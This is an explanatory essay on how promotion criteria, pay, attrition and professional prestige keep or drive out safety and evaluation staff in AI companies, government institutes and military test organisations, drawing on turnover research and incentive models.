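# How career structures keep or drive out safety and evaluation staff in AI companies, government institutes and the military

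## The staff, their careers and how retention is measured

Safety and evaluation staff are people whose main job is to find, measure or prevent hazards in a system that others build or operate. AI companies employ them to test models before release, government institutes to examine the same models from outside, and armed forces to try out weapons and software before troops depend on them. Their work, called assurance, gives decision-makers well-founded confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How long they stay depends partly on who gets promoted, who sets their pay, how managers treat someone who objects to a release, and which employers will want them afterwards. AI companies and institutes are young and publish little about who leaves them, so much of the firmer evidence comes from older fields such as cybersecurity, weapons testing, spaceflight and banking.

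A typical job in an AI company is evaluation researcher. Evaluation researchers build tests of whether a new model can, for instance, help a novice break into a computer network, and run them on successive versions of the model. They write up the results first as an internal assessment for the executives who decide on release, then as a chapter of the safety document that the company publishes with the model.

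A research engineer at a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work from outside the company. He gets access to a company's model, tries to defeat its safeguards, and reports the weaknesses he finds to the developer and his own government. The institute is not a regulator and cannot forbid a launch, so the report's influence depends largely on the competence of the staff who produced it.

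The military counterpart is an analyst in an operational test organisation, which tests weapons under realistic conditions to learn whether they work for the people who will use them. The analyst plans how many firings to hold, in what weather and against what countermeasures, watches ordinary soldiers use the weapon, and writes an evaluation for the officials who decide whether to buy or field it.

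Each of these people has a place on a career ladder, the series of grades through which an employee can rise, each with its own pay and authority. Promotion criteria are the written or unwritten standards of performance used to decide who rises. The unwritten ones can matter a good deal. For example, a company's guide may list "impact" as the test for a senior grade, while a committee decides whether delaying a launch counts as impact for an evaluator. Some ladders have separate grades for specialists and managers, and on some, anyone who isn't promoted in time has to leave.

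### Four ways to lose a specialist

The attrition rate is the share of a group's staff who leave in a year, for any reason. The usual formula, given for example in *The impact of role conflict on turnover intention among faculty members*, divides the number of leavers by the average number of employees over the same period. Using the average matters when a team is growing. If a safety team grows from 20 people to 40 in a year and six people leave, the departures are 30% of the opening headcount, 15% of the closing headcount and 20% of the average, so a critic could cite the highest figure and a press office the lowest.

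People leave when they resign, when their employer dismisses them, or when their employer abolishes their post. Voluntary turnover covers only resignations. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better pay may keep someone who has an outside offer, but it does nothing for someone whose office has lost its budget. The categories can overlap. An analyst who expects a cut may resign before it comes, and a manager can make the job so unpleasant for a critic that the critic resigns. Because of such cases, Hom, Mitchell and colleagues widened the standard classification in *Reviewing employee turnover*. They added involuntary quits and several kinds of staying, and suggested that researchers also look at where leavers end up.

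Exit figures also miss specialists who stay with the employer but move to other work. If three people on a safety team of 30 leave the company and four transfer to product engineering, the company's records show attrition of 10%, but the team has lost seven people, or 23%. The personnel department may well count the four transfers as retention successes. Counting who still does the work each year would catch these transfers, but it would miss people who keep the title and do less of the job. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes research on employees who respond to a bad job by staying in it and putting in less effort.

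### What an attrition rate implies

If a constant share *a* of a group leaves each year, the share of the original members still present after *t* years is (1 − *a*)^*t*. Mean tenure is about 1/*a* years, for the same reason that a die needs six throws on average to show a six. The effect on a team of 40 looks like this:

| Annual attrition | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Mean tenure |
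|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 29 | 24 | 10 years |
| 15% | 34 | 25 | 18 | 6.7 years |
| 25% | 30 | 17 | 9 | 4 years |
| 40% | 24 | 9 | 3 | 2.5 years |

The same formula, (1 − *a*)^3, also gives the long-run share of members with at least three years' service in a team that stays the same size by replacing everyone who leaves. That share is 73% at an attrition rate of 10% and 42% at 25%. A weapon programme or a series of AI models can easily run longer than three years, so at the higher rate most of the people assessing the latest version were not on the team when the early ones were tested.

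Real groups differ from the formula because newcomers are more likely to leave than longer-serving staff, so losses come early and then slow down. Growth also lowers the average length of service. In a team that has doubled within the year, at least half the members have served less than a year even if nobody has left, so a low average there is a sign of hiring.

Whether a departure rate is high depends on the comparison. Allen (2008), in *Retaining Talent*, a guide for personnel managers, cites official figures showing that 23.7% of American workers quit in 2006. He considers 15% a year far too high for managers in a stable manufacturing firm but unremarkable for hourly staff in a shop or restaurant. The natural comparison for a safety team is with engineers and researchers of similar seniority at the same employer, since they face the same labour market and upheavals.

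### Why a list of resignations proves little

To judge whether safety researchers are leaving a company unusually often, readers need to know the size of the group and the departure rate among the company's other staff. If a newspaper names six safety researchers who have left, that is 20% of a group of 30 but only 3% of a group of 200.

Suppose 6 of 30 safety staff left in a year, and 60 of 600 other employees. The rates are 20% and 10%, but 30 people are too few to conclude that safety staff are twice as likely to leave. If each of the 30 had a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* departures would be C(30, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(30−*k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 30. Adding up the probabilities for zero to five departures gives about 0.93, so six or more would leave about 7% of the time even if safety staff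 were no more likely to leave than other employees. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate, given 6 departures out of 30, runs from about 8% to about 39%.

If ten companies each have a safety team of 30 and a true attrition rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of them loses six or more people in a given year is a little over half, compared with about 7% for any single company. Reporters will write about the company that does, even though its true rate is the same as the others'. Departures can also come in clusters. Hom and colleagues describe research from the 1980s in which employees in similar positions in a communication network often quit in clusters, and later work on contagion among colleagues. Where this happens, the chance that a team loses six or more people is higher than 7%, even if its average attrition rate is ordinary.

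Safety staff may still leave at a higher rate than normal, and finding out would not take an unreasonable amount of evidence. If the same 20% left each year for three years, making 18 departures in 90 staff-years, a true rate of 10% would produce at least that many by chance only about once in 300 times. An employer with three years of personnel records could settle the question for itself in an afternoon, but outsiders mostly have only the names of people who left.

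### What predicts leaving

Researchers have studied voluntary turnover for about a century, and they usually report their findings as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other.

Hom and colleagues rank a stated intention to quit as the best single predictor of departure, citing a large meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner published in 2000 and later work by Rubenstein and others. *Positive Affect Predicts Turnover Intention Mediated by Online Work Engagement*, a study of research staff in the technology industry, cites earlier meta-analyses that put the correlation between intention and actual departure between 0.31 and 0.52. That is strong for this field, but it leaves roughly three-quarters or more of the variation unexplained, and many people who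 intend to quit never do. Departures are easier to predict for groups than for individuals. The same paper mentions a comparison of US federal personnel records with a 2005 survey of federal employees, in which the correlation reached 0.7 or more across groups defined by age and experience. An agency can therefore learn from a staff survey that its mid-career testers may be likely to leave, without learning which of them will resign.

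An intention to quit, however, comes just before leaving and does not explain much. To find causes, one has to look further down Allen's list, which ranks 41 predictors from strongest to weakest. The predictors below intentions to quit and job-hunting include commitment to the organisation, the relationship with one's immediate supervisor, clarity about what the job requires, and job satisfaction. Promotion opportunities rank 18th, pay 30th and satisfaction with pay 35th.

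Rubenstein, Eberly, Lee and Mitchell later examined 57 factors, some with data on up to 669,000 people. According to a summary by ScienceForWork, a non-profit that digests management research, salary has a small-to-moderate effect on leaving, while benefits, training, room for career growth, unfair treatment and broken promises by the employer have larger effects. Allen ranks training below pay, but in both accounts pay ranks below the quality of management and the design of the job.

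That result may not hold for safety staff. A correlation reflects only the differences in the samples, and workers who earn slightly more or less than their colleagues are a poor guide to how a government tester would respond to a company offering several times her salary. Allen himself reports that the delivery firm UPS, which paid well above the market and added free health insurance and a generous pension, had annual turnover of 1.8%. The correlations also do not establish causes, and ScienceForWork rates the meta-analysis's design as only moderately suited to showing cause and effect.

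Lee and Mitchell's "unfolding model", which Hom and colleagues call the dominant view today, instead explains many departures by a shock, a jarring event that makes someone think about quitting. The shock may be an unsolicited job offer, or an order that offends the employee's values. It may also set off a plan made long before, such as a return to university. People who leave because of a shock go sooner than those who are merely dissatisfied, and Hom and colleagues conclude from the accumulated research that shocks matter more than dissatisfaction. This fits the public story of many safety resignations, in which a researcher was content until a particular decision. The evidence for the model comes mainly from interviews with people who had already left. Like the researchers in those stories, they may misremember their reasons or embellish them.

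The reasons people stay differ somewhat from the reasons they leave. Research on "job embeddedness" considers an employee's links to colleagues and neighbours, how well the person fits the work, and what they would give up by leaving, including a pension or a respected position. Measuring these ties predicts departures better than attitudes and outside options alone. Hom and colleagues also describe attachment to an occupation, which need not help the employer, because someone devoted to a profession may quit to practise it better elsewhere. This applies to an evaluator who cares a great deal about evaluation and can do it at a rival company, an institute or a non-profit.

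### When departures do harm

Some turnover is harmless. Allen separates functional departures, such as those of poor performers or people who are easy to replace, from dysfunctional ones, which take away strong performers or scarce skills. He also distinguishes avoidable departures from unavoidable ones, such as when someone falls ill or goes back to university.

On average, better performers are less likely to leave. McEvoy and Cascio's *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) pooled 24 studies of 7,717 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving. In a workforce with 15% attrition, split evenly into better and worse performers, that would correspond to about 5% of the better half leaving and 25% of the worse. Results varied widely between studies, though, and the average should reassure an employer only if its own appraisals are accurate. If they overlook good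 evaluation work, the employer may be rating some of its best testers as middling.

Across whole organisations, staff turnover is only weakly associated with lower profits, and somewhat more strongly with worse customer service, quality and safety. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, by Hancock, Allen and colleagues, combined 48 samples. Boudreau, who described the results for the business magazine *CFO*, reports a correlation of −0.03 between turnover and profits, equivalent to about a tenth of one per cent of the variation. The correlation is −0.10 for customer service and −0.12 for quality and safety, which is still under 2% of the variation. *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover*, by Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, drew on 82 studies and also found that turnover is most clearly associated with worse results in the outcomes closest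 to employees' work.

For an evaluation team, the nearest outcomes would be tests finished on time and flaws found before release, and the distant one would be accidents. Accidents are rare and have many causes, so a team could work for years with half its skill gone before the accident record showed any effect. An employer who waits for that record to prove that departures matter will act too late. The averages also come largely from organisations with many people in similar jobs, whereas safety teams are often small. Allen explains that each loss hurts a small organisation more because the leaver is more likely to be the only person with a particular skill, and fewer colleagues can cover the work or step into the post.

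Allen estimates that replacing an employee directly costs up to 50–60% of a year's salary, and 90–200% in total once lost output and training are included. *Mediators and moderators in voluntary turnover intention*, a review of research on the public service, points out that public bodies can also lose institutional memory when a key person leaves. A tester may remember why a previous version failed and which of the manufacturer's reassurances turned out to be empty, and this knowledge is seldom written down.

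Much less is known about departures that the employer imposes. Heavey and colleagues found that the effects of turnover generally did not depend on whether researchers counted all departures or only voluntary ones, but few of the studies they collected looked at dismissals and abolished posts separately. Unlike resignations, cuts can remove an entire team on the same day, leaving nobody to train the successors.

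## How promotion criteria treat work that prevents failures

A promotion committee can look at what a product developer shipped. Customers use the product, and colleagues remember who did what. A safety specialist who did equally good work can point mainly to failures that didn't happen, some of which wouldn't have happened even without the specialist's work.

A clean record is weak evidence that an evaluator is good at preventing failures. Suppose a committee thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be very good or useless. A very good evaluator cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%, while a useless one leaves it at 4%. The chance of three years without an incident is then 94% with a good evaluator and 88% with a useless one. A clean record over those years raises the committee's confidence that she is good from 50% to just under 52%, while an incident would lower it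 to 34%. She therefore stands to lose much more from an incident than she can gain from a clean record, whereas a builder gains something from every successful launch.

### Why firefighters rise

The best-known study of this problem comes from manufacturing. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals and oil to find out why firms so often abandon improvement methods that demonstrably work. They attribute this to a set of feedback loops.

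In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Capability builds up slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, and decays slowly when they stop. A manager who misses a target can close the gap by making people work harder, which helps at once, or by having them improve the process. Improvement takes a few months for a simple machine shop and can take several years in product development.

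Most managers under pressure push staff to work harder. Once staff have no spare hours left, they make time by skipping maintenance and documentation. Output rises for a while because capability takes time to fall. When capability does fall, output falls short again, the manager presses harder, and staff spend even less time on improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same loop can also build capability, since a better process frees time for more improvement, but in most of the organisations they studied it eroded capability.

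Managers often don't notice when staff under pressure cut back on training and maintenance. The paper gives the example of a team that needs six more hours of work per person each week. People give up two hours of breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Staff also have reasons to hide problems from the manager. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped that somebody else's would be discovered first.

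The trap then affects who gets promoted. A firm with frequent breakdowns comes to depend on people who can rescue a late project or restart a production line, and it promotes them. These "war heroes", as Repenning and Sterman call them, tend to favor people like themselves when they reach senior posts. One project leader attributed their advancement to delivering programmes under duress. If the same thing happens in a technology company, specialists in prevention will eventually face a promotion committee of people who rose by handling emergencies.

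The chemicals company Du Pont is one of two cases in which a firm got out of the trap. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team under a manager named Winston Ledet built a simulation and turned it into a role-playing game that let mechanics and managers see the results of skipping maintenance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

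The second case is a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. Pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. When they made the fix, it took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

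This is good evidence that prevention can pay and that firms neglect it anyway. But it doesn't come from a controlled test, and the plants that took up the programme early may have had better managers. The Lima figures also come largely from conference papers about the refinery's own programme. The claim about promotion has weaker support because it rests on what engineers and managers told the researchers, who did not count how many firefighters and preventers each firm promoted.

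A member of Du Pont's modelling team predicted that once problems became rarer, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost-cutting later shrank the workforce and limited the programme, and Ledet took early retirement and brought the game to other firms. A finance department could likewise treat a few quiet years as a reason to cut a safety team.

### One person with two tasks

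The managers Repenning and Sterman studied misread their own results, but economists have shown that safety work can suffer even when everyone fully understands the situation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. The multitask problem is that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that is hard to measure.

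A small version of their model fits an engineer who both builds a system and checks it for hazards. Let *e*₁ be her effort on building and *e*₂ her effort on safety, and let α₁ and α₂ be the rewards, in pay or promotion prospects, for each unit of effort. Her effort costs her

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *k*·*e*₁·*e*₂.

The squared terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more of it she does. The last term, with *k* between 0 and 1, means that time spent on one task also makes the other more burdensome. She chooses the efforts that give her the largest reward after subtracting this cost, so for each task she continues until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

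α₁ = *e*₁ + *k*·*e*₂ and α₂ = *e*₂ + *k*·*e*₁.

Multiplying the first equation by *k* and subtracting it from the second leaves α₂ − *k*α₁ = (1 − *k*²)·*e*₂, and therefore

*e*₂ = (α₂ − *k*α₁)/(1 − *k*²).

The reward for building enters with a minus sign, so an employer can reduce safety effort by paying more for launches, without changing the reward for safety. The results for *k* = 0.8 are as follows.

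| Reward for building | Reward for safety | Building effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 1.125 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 1.125 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

Raising the reward for building by an eighth, from 1.0 to 1.125, reduces safety effort from 0.28 to zero. Cutting the reward from 1.0 to 0.9 instead raises safety effort by 80% and lowers her total effort by only about 5%. The effect is this large because *k* is high, meaning that the two tasks compete closely for the same hours and attention. If *k* were zero, safety effort would be 0.9 whatever the reward for building.

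The employer could also raise the reward for safety, as in the last row, but only if it can tell how much safety work she did. When the measure is poor, a large reward depends mostly on luck, and a cautious employee will want compensation for the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should pay for results in any other task that competes with it for the employee's effort. If nobody can measure safety work, α₂ is zero, and in the example any positive reward for building then reduces safety effort to zero.

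The example assumes that the engineer knows the rewards in advance, that each reward rises linearly with effort, and that better safety work never makes the product more successful. It also assumes that she would do no safety work without a reward, which poorly describes many people who choose this career. If she values each unit of safety effort at *m* for its own sake, α₂ in the formula becomes α₂ + *m*. With *m* = 0.2, her safety effort is 0.83 when the reward for building is 1.0 and 0.56 when it is 1.125, and it falls to zero only when that reward reaches 1.375. With this motivation, it takes a larger reward for building to make her give up safety work, but she still does less of it as that reward rises.

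Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat wage. In their example, an employee has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and any attention she gives to one is lost to the other. The whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. The best of the simple contracts they consider then pays a flat wage with no bonus. Any bonus for the measured task would lead her to give it all her attention, whereas on a flat wage she has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as her employer asks.

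Flat pay alone may not remove the reward for building in a technology company. An engineer with no bonus still wants to be promoted, and the committee may base promotions on launches.

Another of their results supports having separate safety staff. When an employer can divide many small tasks between two people, it should give one person the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. The builder can then focus on launches while someone else makes sure testing isn't neglected. But the model covers how people divide their time, not how they compete for promotion, and the builder and the tester may still compete for the same senior post.

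### When specialists compete with builders

A promotion differs from a bonus in that one candidate's success is usually another's failure. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, which appeared as a journal article in 1981, compared such contests with payment by output. In the simplest case, two workers each produce an amount that depends partly on their own investment in skill and partly on luck. Whoever produces more receives the higher salary *W*₁, and the other receives *W*₂. Each invests up to the point where

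(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g* = the cost of a little more investment,

where *g* is the increase in the chance of winning that a little more output brings. A bigger gap between the salaries makes people try harder, and a bigger role for luck makes them try less.

The theory explains why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills are the same. The president's salary is a prize that motivates the people below. Contests also suit employers who can tell which of two people did better but can't easily measure what each produced. Lazear and Rosen find that when workers don't mind risk, a well-designed contest induces exactly as much investment from them as paying them for each unit they produce.

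That result depends on the employer judging both contestants' output on the same scale. Suppose instead that a builder and a safety specialist each contribute one unit of value, but the committee sees all of the builder's unit and only half of the specialist's. If each score also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the specialist wins the promotion 24% of the time. Her chance of winning two promotions in a row against similar rivals is about 6%, compared with 25% in even contests. A little extra output also raises her chance of promotion by only about 39% as much as it would in an even contest.

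A promotion committee that values safety work can still promote very few safety specialists if its evidence about their talent is poor. Suppose that builders and specialists are equally talented on average and equally varied, and that the committee knows this. Its evidence about builders has an error half as large as the spread in talent, and its evidence about specialists has an error twice as large as that spread. A sensible committee gives less weight to poor evidence, so it assumes that a specialist with an excellent file is probably nearer the average than she looks. Its estimates are unbiased on average for both groups. But if it promotes everyone it estimates to be at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, it will promote about one builder in 21 and one specialist in 2,500, even though roughly one in 15 of each group is really that good.

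Unlike the worker in the one-person model, a full-time specialist has no building work to shift towards, so her testing may stay excellent while her career stalls. She can accept her grade, look for another employer or transfer to a product team. Cutting the builders' bonuses won't help her if the committee keeps ranking candidates by what they launched. Better evidence about her work would help, as would senior posts open only to specialists. Lazear and Rosen find that contests between workers of the same type lead to efficient investment, provided the employer can tell the types apart.

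Lazear and Rosen's model of promotion as a contest understates one difficulty for safety specialists, because it treats each worker's output as independent of everyone else's. In a real company, a specialist who delays a launch hurts the record of the builder responsible for it, who may be competing with her for promotion or may later sit on her promotion committee. The model also leaves out the low prestige of testing, promotion rules set by law, and the salary she could get elsewhere.

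### What responsible-AI staff report

The models show what could happen under certain assumptions. Research on actual practice in AI has relied mostly on interviews with people in "responsible AI", which covers the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. The early studies are now mainly of historical interest because companies have since created many more formal posts in the field.

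Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, with questions that covered performance reviews and incentives. They recruited interviewees through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were based in the United States. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee described volunteers who couldn't work out how to include this work in their performance evaluations. Some volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, at some risk to their advancement. In several cases, the organisation set up a full-time team only after seeing what the volunteers had found.

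Most interviewees said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. Product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue, so specialists tried to express their results in those terms or argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. Researchers, by contrast, build careers on publications, and the practical faults of a commercial product may be too specific, or the data too private, to publish. A few organisations did make responsible-AI work part of a paid role and reward it. Some interviewees left their employers between the interviews and October 2020, but without their number or a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether appraisal drove them out.

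*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from a period when more companies had dedicated ethics teams. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were generally friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team in delaying a product.

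Companies were guided by metrics they called "North Stars", such as revenue or monthly users, and Ali and colleagues conclude that employees were likely to be judged on how much they contributed to these. A product manager who stopped to examine an ethical concern could put a promotion at risk. One specialist had been told that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethics measure one of the North Stars. Frequent reorganisations made this worse. One intern had three bosses during a three-month placement, and a boss who has managed someone for a month can't know much about the problems that person has prevented.

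Only one quoted interviewee fully explains why he left a job. He had started his company's AI ethics work and realised that if a serious problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought that people in his position were often too junior to be making such decisions. Promotion was not his reason for leaving, but one can infer that promotion criteria may have contributed indirectly, since a company that doesn't promote its specialists will leave junior people to deliver bad news to senior ones.

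In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in technology, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. One manager told them that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that someone who couldn't ship a product couldn't get promoted. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsible use would look like. New promotion criteria will achieve little where staff don't know what responsible use involves.

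Smith and colleagues also tested which workplace conditions were associated with which practices. Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices, most strongly with those that need money and other people's time, such as audits. They were not significantly associated with protecting private data or with documenting data and models. Leadership commitment, written principles and policies were associated with all eight. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of carrying out adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This is less than 14 times the probability. If 4% of respondents without such a policy did this testing, about 38% of those with one would. These are correlations in a single survey, and a company that already takes safety seriously may well introduce incentives, policies and audits together.

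By 2026 the formal position of responsible AI specialists had clearly improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individual enthusiasts improvising, while those from 2023 onwards describe specialised engineers, designers and policy analysts with defined duties. In several recent studies, good documentation for the continuing evaluation of models was a key performance indicator for some practitioners, which kept them doing this laborious work. Such work seldom earned any reward in the earlier studies. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that many practitioners now have responsible AI among their official tasks, but that the industry's speed and pursuit of profit often discourage them from doing it properly.

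The complaint that appraisal favours launches is fairly credible because it recurs in different samples and years, and because product managers, who stand to gain from such a system, make it as well as ethics staff. But these interview studies don't show how much this preference affects careers, because none of them compared the promotion rates of specialists and builders, or followed people to see whether those passed over were more likely to leave. The samples may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies.

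These findings also don't apply directly to the people who test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack. They work closer to the release decision than most fairness specialists did in 2019, and their results may appear in a published safety document that a promotion committee can read. A company could check whether they fare better by comparing how long evaluators and product engineers of equal seniority wait for promotion.

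### Counting defects and blocked releases

Counting the defects a specialist found or the releases she blocked is an easy way to show promotion committees safety work they might otherwise miss, but it rewards the wrong things, and specialists can inflate both numbers.

Judging testers by how many defects they find favours those who find many small ones. A tester can report one flaw as five, concentrate on parts of the system where flaws are common, or hold some back until the next appraisal period. The multitask formula also applies within the safety job, where *e*₁ is effort spent hunting for minor, countable flaws and *e*₂ is effort spent on the slow search for the rare flaw that could cause a disaster. Raising the reward for the count reduces effort on the slow search. Some people will also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her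 classes answers to questions on a state test to improve her own performance rating.

Promotion criteria that count outputs also penalise prevention. If the Lima refinery had promoted mechanics for the number of pumps they repaired, the fall from more than 640 failures to 131 would have cut the repairs they could claim by about four-fifths. Ali and colleagues' interviewees got the best results when product teams consulted them early, while still deciding what to build. A specialist who talks a team out of a dangerous design at that stage has no flaw to find later and no release to block, so that work adds nothing to a count of either.

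Promoting evaluators based on how many releases they block encourages false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed releases are dangerous, and an evaluator's test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. She blocks an average of 13.5 releases per hundred. If she lowers her threoshold so that the test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the others, she blocks 33. Her score more than doubles, but the company avoids only one more dangerous release for every 200 proposed, and its builders have good reason to stop taking her seriously. Penalizing her for each delay would encourage her to approve too many releases.

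Some practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having no metrics. Once a number exists, people ask what value they have to reach. Engineers who were offered a tool for checking fairness asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, a question with no good answer. Documentation targets carry a similar risk. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed worried that the paperwork could become a compliance exercise.

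Peer review works better for this kind of work because other specialists can judge a test without waiting for an accident. They can ask whether it covered the likely ways of misuse, whether the evaluator tried hard enough to break the system, and whether the conclusions follow from the results. Their reviews give the committee the better evidence that the specialist with the one-in-2,500 chance lacked. However, reviewers in a small field are likely to be friends or rivals of the candidate. They may also reward an elegant method over a useful one.

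An employer can plant known flaws in a system to help judge how thorough a tester is. If a colleague secretly plants 20 and the tester finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine flaws, she is finding about three-quarters of the flaws, which suggests that the system has about 40 genuine ones and that 10 remain undiscovered. Scoring her on the share of planted flaws she finds rewards thoroughness, and she can't raise the score by splitting one flaw into five reports. The score will overstate her thoroughness if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, which may well happen when the worst hazards are of a kind nobody has thought of.

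Appraising staff over a longer period allows for the delay between prevention and its benefits. The three employees who brought the programme to Lima would have had a poor review after six months, with maintenance costs up by 30%, and an excellent one a few years later. After two years, the committee could check which of an evaluator's warnings came true and what she missed. Serious incidents are too rare to judge her by, as the arithmetic of the clean record showed, but smaller events are common enough. Before each release, she could write down the probability of such an event, for example that outsiders will get round a particular safeguard within three months.

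A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 30% of the time, an evaluator who always says 30% averages 0.21, and an alarmist who always says 90% averages 0.57. Exaggerating worsens an evaluator's score under this method, but would improve it if she were scored on how many releases she blocked. The forecasts have to be about the version the company releases, or her score will suffer whenever the builders heed her warning and fix the problem.

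Reviewing the specialist's work later also requires someone who remembers it or a record of it, because colleagues leave and a reorganisation can replace her manager well within two years. Unless she and her reviewers write down at the time what she warned about and what the builders changed as a result, the next manager will have little besides the launch dates to judge her by.

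## The prestige of building and of testing

Fair promotion criteria may not keep evaluators in a company where colleagues have little respect for evaluation. Prestige is the esteem that people in an occupation have for a kind of work and for those who do it. It often goes with pay and formal rank, but American lawyers, for example, rank legal specialties more by intellectual difficulty than by pay. An evaluator may have the same grade and salary as an engineer on a product team and still find that new recruits want to join the product team.

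Prestige affects careers long before anyone is considered for promotion. It influences which jobs graduates apply for, so a team with little prestige has fewer good candidates. Researchers tend to cite work they admire, and citations help its author get the next job. Builders ask colleagues they respect for advice while the design can still change, and send everyone else the finished product to check. Testers who could join a more admired team may also leave at the first opportunity.

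This can do damage that attrition figures don't show. Suppose a team of 40 has 20 testers who could easily get a development job and 20 who couldn't. If 25% of the first group and 5% of the second leave each year, about 8 of the first and 17 of the second remain after three years. If 15% of each group left each year instead, the team would shrink to about the same size but keep about 12 of each.

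### Purity and status

In his 1981 article "Status and Status Strain in the Professions", the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professionals most respect colleagues whose work involves the profession's own knowledge and as little else as possible. A consultant, for example, practises a purer kind of medicine than a general practitioner, who has already separated the patient's medical problem from worries about work and family. AcaWiki's *Honor among lawyers*, a summary of research on legal prestige, gives a simpler version, in which the most respected members of a profession do the most abstract work. The public instead admires professionals who deal directly with messy problems. The "strain" in Abbott's title arises because professionals gain status among their colleagues by withdrawing from the work that the public values them for.

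Professional knowledge in machine learning is mainly about algorithms, the design of models and the mathematics of training them. Someone inventing a training method can work almost entirely within that knowledge. An evaluator testing whether a model would help a novice break into a computer network also has to think about novices, networks, the law and the release date. Abbott's theory therefore predicts that researchers will respect the evaluator less than the inventor, even if the evaluator's problem is harder.

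It also predicts a ranking among evaluators. Someone who devises a general way to measure deception in models should have higher status than a colleague who applies it to each new version, and that colleague should have higher status than whoever reads user complaints. Ambitious evaluators would then gradually move from running tests to writing about how to test.

The prediction could fail if colleagues care more about whom a person works for than about how messy the work is. Sandefur's *Work and Honor in the Law* contrasts Abbott's theory with the "client-type thesis", which holds that lawyers respect colleagues who serve powerful clients. If the same is true in AI, an evaluator who briefs the chief executive or a government minister will have high standing even if the work is messy, while one who tests features for a junior product manager will not.

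Impure work can also raise a professional's status. *Professional Impurities* discusses impurity in expertise, jurisdictions, clients, organisations and politics, and argues that some of these impurities may raise status while others threaten it. For example, an evaluator who gives evidence to a parliament is doing political work and may well be more respected for it.

Most building work isn't pure either. Many engineers at an AI company work mainly on customer requests and billing systems, and by Abbott's reasoning a researcher who works out how a model represents a lie should outrank them. Machine learning also has no licensing body to define its core knowledge. If researchers come to regard evaluation as a scientific problem in its own right, evaluation's standing should rise.

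### Why students avoid testing careers

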